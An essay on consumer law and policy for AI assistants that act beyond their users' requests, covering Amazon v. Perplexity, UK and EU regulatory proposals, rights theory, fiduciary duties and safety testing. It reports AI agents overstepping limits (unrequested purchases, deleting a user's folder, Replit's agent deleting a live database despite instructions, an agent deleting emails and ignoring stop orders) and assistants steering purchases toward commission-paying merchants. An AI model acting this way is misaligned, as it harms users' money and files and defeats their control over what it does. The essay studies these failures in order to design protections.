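The best-known lawsuit about shopping assistants is between two companies. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the Comet browser and its shopping assistant. Amazon had told Perplexity that its products could not use the store, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon identify and block it. A district court barred the assistant from Amazon's site in March 2026, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August.

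The appeal depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which punishes whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court reasoned that "whoever" means a person and that the assistant is a tool. The assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received instructions back, but only the user's own browser communicated with Amazon, so the court concluded that it was the user who accessed the site. The court also worried that a broader reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

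Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The decision doesn't establish that a user who accesses a shop through an assistant also placed the order and made the payment, though a bank or a grocer may be tempted to quote it against a consumer for that purpose. The court was interpreting a hacking statute in a case where users had directed the assistant, and nobody claimed that the assistant had bought anything against their wishes. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI."

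The technical facts could even favour Fowler. Operator used a browser that ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI's equipment communicated with Instacart. The decision leaves open whether that arrangement would lead to a different answer. It also allows Amazon to enforce its terms of use by other means, so shops can still try to keep assistants out by contract.

### Why no case concerns an exceeded request

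No public enforcement action or reported judgment appears to deal with a consumer's assistant that did more than its user asked. This absence is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because Apple's in-app purchase case came after tens of thousands of complaints, and assistants that can spend money are much newer and have far fewer users.

Complaints about assistants also tend to be hard to trace because companies classify them differently. The grocer may record a refund request, the card company a suspected fraud, and the assistant's provider a software bug. Any of them may pay the $31.43 to settle the complaint, which helps that consumer but leaves no judgment and often no public record. There is also no complaint to record when the consumer hasn't noticed the charge.

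Evidence was easier to collect in the Microsoft case than it would be for unrequested actions by an assistant. Everyone had received the same emails, and the ACCC says reports from consumers were critical in revealing the Classic plan. Its staff also read discussions on Reddit. To prove that an assistant exceeded a request, an authority needs the request, the settings and the log of what the assistant did, which are usually held by the provider, for many users who asked for different things.

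Regulators could require providers to count refund requests for unrequested purchases and report the number each year. They would then know fairly soon whether they had a case. The count would be imperfect, since some customers will claim they never asked for a purchase they regret. But even a rough figure would be better than waiting for newspaper columnists to report unrequested purchases of their own.

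### Preparations in the UK and the EU

British regulators have started to coordinate before any such case arises. The CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority, the data protection regulator and the communications regulator Ofcom, which together form the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), published a joint statement on personal AI agents on 30 October 2026. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes the statement as covering the regulators' current work, their plans to collaborate, and how existing law applies to these agents.

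A joint statement from regulators makes sense because one mistake can concern several of them. An assistant that misunderstands a user's email and pays the wrong company raises questions of data protection, payments and consumer law. But a joint statement creates no new right to a refund, and the consumer still has to work out where to complain.

The DRCF (2026) followed this on 16 November with a letter to ministers setting out what the regulators expect of firms launching personal agents. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the DRCF's complaint that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Tom Loosemore, who writes about digital government, wants ministers to be equally firm about agents that use public services, where a mistake could cost someone far more than a grocery bill.

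The law firm Bristows notes a related concern in the Financial Conduct Authority's Mills Review, that consumers may find it hard to undo financial decisions an agent made without human checkpoints. An unwanted insurance policy can be harder to reverse than an unwanted shoe purchase, particularly if the agent cancelled the old policy first. Bristows also expects the UK's new subscription rules, including renewal reminders, in spring 2027, which would help a British user in case B.

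The European Commission currently coordinates national authorities when a company breaks consumer law in several countries, but it can't investigate or fine the company itself. It wants to do both in large cases that significantly affect consumers across the EU, and a revision of the Consumer Protection Cooperation Regulation, proposed together with the Digital Fairness Act, would let it. Companies based outside the EU would also have to appoint a legal representative there to cooperate with authorities, Xinhua reports.

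The proposed maximum fine of 6% of worldwide turnover is a considerable increase. In coordinated cases today, national law must set the maximum at 4% or more of turnover in the countries concerned. For a provider with €10 billion in worldwide sales, including €1 billion from those countries, the maximum must be at least €40 million today. The Commission's maximum would be €600 million.

A fine goes to the public budget, so none of the €600 million would reach people with unwanted subscriptions. Consumers would benefit if the threat of a fine persuaded the company to offer refunds, which coordinated cases can already secure through voluntary commitments. The Commission would also have to choose its cases, and a company that misleads millions with one email is much easier to pursue than one whose assistant makes a different mistake for each user.

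## Whether a rights framing fits

Public authorities will rarely pursue an assistant's individual mistakes, so consumers need something they can use themselves. A right not to have an assistant act unasked is an obvious candidate. Lawyers use "right" to mean several different things, so the effect of this right on the five cases depends on which kind the legislator chooses.

### Claims, powers and immunities

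The American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld separated these meanings in a 1913 article. A claim is a right that someone else do something or refrain from doing it. If Anna lends Ben €50, Anna has a claim to repayment and Ben has a duty to repay. A power is the ability to change a legal position, as Anna does when she makes a will or accepts an offer for her car. An immunity prevents someone else from changing a person's legal position. If Ben signs a contract to sell Anna's flat without her permission, Anna still owns the flat, because Ben has no power to sell it.

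Existing consumer law contains all three, and they demand different amounts of work from the consumer:

| Rule | Kind of right | What the consumer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling within 14 days | Power | Tell the merchant in time |
| Silence is not consent | Immunity | Nothing |
| Refund of an unauthorised payment | Claim | Report the payment, and sue if the bank refuses |
| Compensation for a deleted folder | Claim | Prove the damage and pursue the provider |

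A right not to have an assistant act unasked could be an immunity against merchants. The egg order would then leave Fowler's legal position unchanged, so Fowler would owe nothing. The grocer would bear the loss, which is also the objection to the European Law Institute's similar rule. But Operator had already paid, so Fowler would still have needed a claim to get the money back.

The right could instead be a claim against the provider for breaking a duty it owed its customer, and the sale would stand. Only this version helps in case D, because deleting a folder destroys photographs without changing anyone's legal position. This is the more promising version and the one worth testing against the arguments for and against.

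### Choice without financial loss

Suppose Operator had bought eggs for $4, less than Fowler could have found alone, from a company that Fowler boycotts. Fowler would have lost no money, so most consumer law remedies would have nothing to compensate, but the purchase would still have infringed a right to decide.

Bartholomew and Becher, writing in The Regulatory Review, argue that choosing one's own purchases might matter because people express their values and form their tastes through what they buy, and because shopping gives them practice in comparing and judging that they use elsewhere. This argument is much stronger for a purchase that the user meant to decide personally than for grocery shopping that people deliberately hand over, since those people have decided that they can do without the practice.

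There is some evidence that users care whether an assistant oversteps its authority. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites research on "delegation regret", which found that people often regret it when an assistant does so, even if they rate the result as a success.

A right that individuals can enforce also doesn't depend on a regulator's priorities. A consumer whose complaint is too unusual to interest the Federal Trade Commission could take it to small claims court.

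### Anchors in the EU Charter and the UN Guidelines

Article 38 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires Union policies to ensure "a high level of consumer protection". This is a principle rather than an individual right. Under Article 52(5), courts can use principles to interpret or review the laws that implement them, but a consumer can't sue a company for breaching one. Article 38 might still affect how a court decides a close question of interpretation, such as whether software can "explicitly acknowledge" a duty to pay.

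Article 8 of the Charter contains a real right to data protection, and the GDPR gives it effect against companies. This right is useful in case D because photographs of identifiable people are personal data, and companies that process them must take appropriate measures against accidental loss or destruction. Article 82 of the GDPR allows compensation for non-material damage, which could include distress over photographs that nobody can restore. The user would have to show that the provider was legally responsible for processing those files. The Court of Justice has held that a data breach doesn't in itself prove that the safeguards were inadequate, but the company responsible has to prove that they were appropriate.

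Article 8 also guarantees access to one's data. A user is normally entitled to a free copy within a month, which should include much of the record of what the user asked and what the assistant did. That record would be useful to anyone complaining about an unrequested purchase.

Neither of these data protection rules forbids unrequested actions as such. Article 22 of the GDPR comes closer, giving people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In the standard examples, an organisation uses software to make a decision about a person, such as refusing a loan or rejecting a job application. An assistant instead makes decisions on behalf of a person who chose to use it.

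A lawyer could still argue that buying eggs is such a decision, since a contract of sale has legal effects. In *SCHUFA* (2023) the Court of Justice read "decision" broadly enough to include a credit agency's score that a lender relied on heavily. But Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract between the person and the company responsible for the data, or that the person has explicitly consented to. A user who switched on automatic purchases has probably given that consent, at least for purchases within the limits they set. Fowler had asked only for a search, so neither exception clearly covers the eggs. A court might still doubt that the legislature meant Article 22 to apply to grocery purchases. In case D the user would have to argue that losing the photographs was as significant as a legal effect.

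In *SCHUFA*, the Court held that Article 22 is a prohibition, which companies must respect whether or not anybody invokes it. A provision can therefore be called a right and still require companies to comply without being asked.

The United Nations Guidelines for Consumer Protection, which the General Assembly adopted in 1985 and revised in 2015, list consumers' "legitimate needs". These include information that lets people choose according to their own wishes, and protection in electronic commerce no weaker than in other commerce. A campaigner could quote the provision on electronic commerce to argue that customers of an AI assistant deserve as much protection as customers of a human shopping service. But the guidelines are recommendations to governments, so a consumer couldn't rely on them in court, and a legislator who wanted a right against unrequested actions would have to write it.

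### Noticing, claiming and consenting

Users can't invoke a right over something they haven't noticed. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users of AI agents about ways agents depart from what users expect. The failures these users considered most severe were also those they thought hardest to notice. In case B, the user may pay €20 a month for half a year before looking at a statement.

A statutory right would make it easier for consumers who notice an unrequested $31.43 purchase to win a claim, but the amount would still hardly justify a day in court. Fixed compensation for each breach would help. European airline passengers can already claim this for long delays without proving a loss. If consumers could claim €50 for each unrequested purchase, more of them would complain, but some would also claim for purchases they had requested.

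Consent is a more awkward problem. Automatic shopping would be illegal even for people who want it if users could not waive the right, but providers would ask everyone to waive it at set-up if the law allowed a complete waiver. A sensible law would let users waive the right only for a specified kind of task, so that allowing grocery orders would not also allow flight bookings.

Even that may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day in which an assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked. Some participants approved or rejected each action themselves, and others left the review to an AI model. A third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting,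 and opening private information. This is fairly close to the choice of approval levels in the proposed Digital Fairness Act.

The group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so careless permissions at set-up were not the main reason. They then said yes when the assistant asked, and users had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. Participants may have been less careful than they would be with their own money and files. Still, a right not to have the assistant act unasked does not protect users from actions they have approved.

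### Helpful initiative

A strict right would also forbid some things that users want. Suppose a user asks for a dentist's appointment on Tuesday at three, and the assistant points out that the user has a train to catch at half past two. The user didn't ask for the warning, and the assistant could have made the appointment without it.

A legislator could limit the right to actions that have consequences outside the conversation. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures in people's dealings with AI agents, similarly describes unrequested actions as cases where an agent turned a request for information into "an action with consequences". Case A fits that description, unlike the warning about the train.

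Deciding what the assistant may do is harder when the user is asleep and a fraudster is emptying their account. Several European legal systems already have rules for people who help without being asked. A neighbour who calls a plumber to a flooded flat while the owner is abroad can generally recover the cost if the call was in the owner's interest and matched the owner's presumed wishes. A similar exception seems reasonable for an assistant that blocks a suspicious payment, because the user can release it in the morning. Extending the exception to purchases would be risky, because a provider could nearly always claim it thought the customer would be pleased.

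Users currently seem to complain more about too much initiative than about too little. In the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues analysed, complaints that the assistant exceeded the request (7.5%) or didn't ask first (4.2%) were more common than complaints that it asked needlessly (1.2%). Many of the posts came from forums about coding tools, and people tend to post about dramatic failures, so these figures are only a rough guide to what ordinary consumers prefer.

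### The European Digital Rights position

European Digital Rights (EDRi) has campaigned for a "rights-based" Digital Fairness Act, but its proposals mainly place duties on companies rather than give users more rights to invoke. Its position paper, *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat, 2026), argues that compliance "should not depend on disclosures or user vigilance". It proposes a duty of "structural fairness", under which companies would have to prove that their designs are fair, necessary and proportionate. Companies would also keep logs of their design decisions and experiments. If an authority had found a company's practice illegal, it could presume that the company's next use of that practice was illegal too.

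This proposal justifies its rules by fundamental rights but frames them as duties. The two are compatible in Hohfeld's analysis, because a duty owed to consumers gives them a claim. The proposal would shift the burden from the user to the provider. In case E, the provider would have to explain why its assistant had picked the €75 pair of shoes, and the user would no longer have to show that the commission influenced the choice.

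The European Commission's proposal of November 2026 relies more on settings. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that Article 17 largely requires companies to provide an off switch for addictive features such as autoplay, although the Commission had considered requiring companies to turn them off by default. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in. Domínguez de Olazábal also warns that an off switch must not become a defence for manipulation. A company could use an assistant's "never ask" setting as a defence in the same way.

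Other academics share part of this view. Albert, Sax and Helberger want traders to bear the burden of proof because a service's design can conceal how it steers people. Some consumer groups criticise the proposal, but BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026) supports it for introducing clearer guardrails.

The technology industry objects to both approaches. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) told the Commission before the proposal that a general duty of fairness by design would create vague standards, and that reversing the burden of proof would encourage "defensive over-compliance". This worry is partly justified for assistants. A provider afraid of liability might make its assistant ask about everything, which might not protect users, since Yan's participants approved much of what they should have refused. The objection to reversing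 the burden of proof is less convincing, since the Digital Content Directive already places that burden on providers of ongoing services.

In *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026), CCIA, another trade association, criticizes the proposal itself. It expects several authorities to supervise the same practices, including those of AI agents. It also fears that the ban on repeatedly asking users to reconsider a choice could cover reminders to switch on multi-factor authentication. This is much the same problem as with the warning about the train, and the legislature could solve it with an exception for security messages.

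### A duty of loyalty

A fiduciary is someone who must put another person's interests first, such as a trustee who looks after a child's inheritance. A fiduciary may not secretly profit from the position, even if the other person loses nothing. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that fiduciary duty does not currently extend to conversational AI, so a court or legislature would have to impose it.

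In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that the companies behind AI assistants should be treated as fiduciaries because they control how the assistant behaves, users can't check whether it serves them, and users come to rely on it. Lange holds that a company that designs its assistant to appear to act for the user has undertaken to do so, even if its terms deny this. As a fiduciary, the company would owe four duties: loyalty, which forbids it to put its own interests above the user's; care, which requires competent and informed decisions; good faith, which limits the purposes for which it may change the assistant; and candour, which requires it to disclose important facts.

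Placing these duties on the company makes sense. Kolt (2025) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that legal scholars have firmly rejected the idea that AI agents act out of self-interest. The businesses that run them do have interests, however, and can build those interests into the software. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a company that supplies secret instructions that may conflict with the user's.

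A duty of loyalty is meant for cases like E. Under Lange's account, a company must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. Otherwise it must neutralise the conflict so that it doesn't affect decisions, and if that is impossible, it must stop the activity. The provider in case E could eliminate the conflict by no longer taking commission on purchases. The user wouldn't have to prove that the commission caused the €15 overspend, because acting under the conflict is already a breach. This duty goes further than the proposed Digital Fairness Act, which would let the provider keep the commission if it disclosed the commission and the user approved the purchase.

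Nobody profited from deleting the folder in case D, so loyalty in the narrow sense is irrelevant. The duty of care is more useful. Lange includes in it an obligation to find out about harm, so a provider would be in breach if it could have discovered that its drafting tool was deleting folders but never looked. Lange's framework covers how companies organise themselves rather than individual legal remedies, so it would not by itself compensate the user. Looking for harm also means watching users more closely, which Lange acknowledges is a form of power over them.

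The most serious criticism comes from the American legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen, who in 2019 attacked a broader proposal to treat digital companies as fiduciaries for their users' data. They argued that a company that earns its money by exploiting users' attention can't also put those users first, and that calling it a fiduciary might make stronger regulation seem unnecessary. Lange replies by limiting the duties to assistants that people use and rely on over time, and by presenting them as an addition to regulation and competition policy.

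That reply works better for case E than for many of Lange's own examples. A company that trains its assistant to keep people engaged may be unable to separate its commercial interest from the assistant's behaviour, but a commission is easy to separate. Britain banned commissions on retail investment advice at the end of 2012. Some advisers then stopped serving people with little to invest, and a similar ban might leave poorer users without a free shopping assistant. The narrower scope is also a drawback, since someone who tries an assistant once to buy shoes may not have relied on it long enough to be owed loyalty. Neither the duty nor the conflict-of-interest clause in the proposed Digital Fairness Act would suit a shop's own assistant.

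### Safety duties backed by testing

A legislator could instead treat unrequested actions as a safety defect, like brakes that sometimes fail. The provider would have to test its assistant before release, keep the rate of unrequested actions below a set limit, monitor it in use, and withdraw or repair any version that exceeded the limit. Users would not have to invoke a right. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation protects health and safety rather than files and bank balances, so this approach would need new legislation.

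Case D suits this approach well, because telling an assistant what not to do is an unreliable safeguard. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports that Replit's coding agent deleted a live database although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Yan mentions a safety researcher whose agent began deleting emails despite an instruction to confirm before acting, and carried on when told to stop. A safety rule would have saved the photographs if it had required the drafting tool to have no access to the delete function, or required every assistant to move deleted files to a folder from which the user could restore them for 30 days.

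Researchers can already measure whether agents stay within their limits. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave agents computer security tasks, first without restrictions and then with a stated boundary. It verified violations in 4.4% to 32.2% of the trials with a boundary. Models of nearly equal ability differed considerably in how well they stayed within the boundary, which suggests that a provider could reduce violations without selling a less capable assistant.

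A test can give a misleadingly good result. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents did more than they were asked during harmless tasks. When the prompt spelled out what the agent was authorised to do, Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped. Without that statement, it overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios. Consumers rarely spell out what an assistant may not touch, so a provider that tested only with explicit authorisation could report a perfect score for a product that deletes its customers' folders.

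Independent testers should write the tasks in the way ordinary people talk, keep them secret, and compare the results with complaints from actual use. This would be expensive, especially for small providers. The cost is easier to justify for deleting files and spending money than for formatting a letter, so the duty could start with actions that users can't reverse.

For case E, testing would catch an assistant that regularly spends €75 when the limit is €60, but it would probably miss one that picks a €59 pair over an equally good €45 pair because the merchant pays commission. No test of whether an assistant obeys its instructions can detect that kind of steering, so a duty of loyalty would still be necessary.

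A low failure rate also doesn't compensate the people who are harmed. If an assistant deletes the wrong folder once in 10,000 tasks and its users give it five million tasks a month, 500 people a month lose their files. They should be able to claim compensation even if the assistant did well in testing. Similarly, a car maker has to pay when a defective brake injures someone, even if the model passed every approval test.
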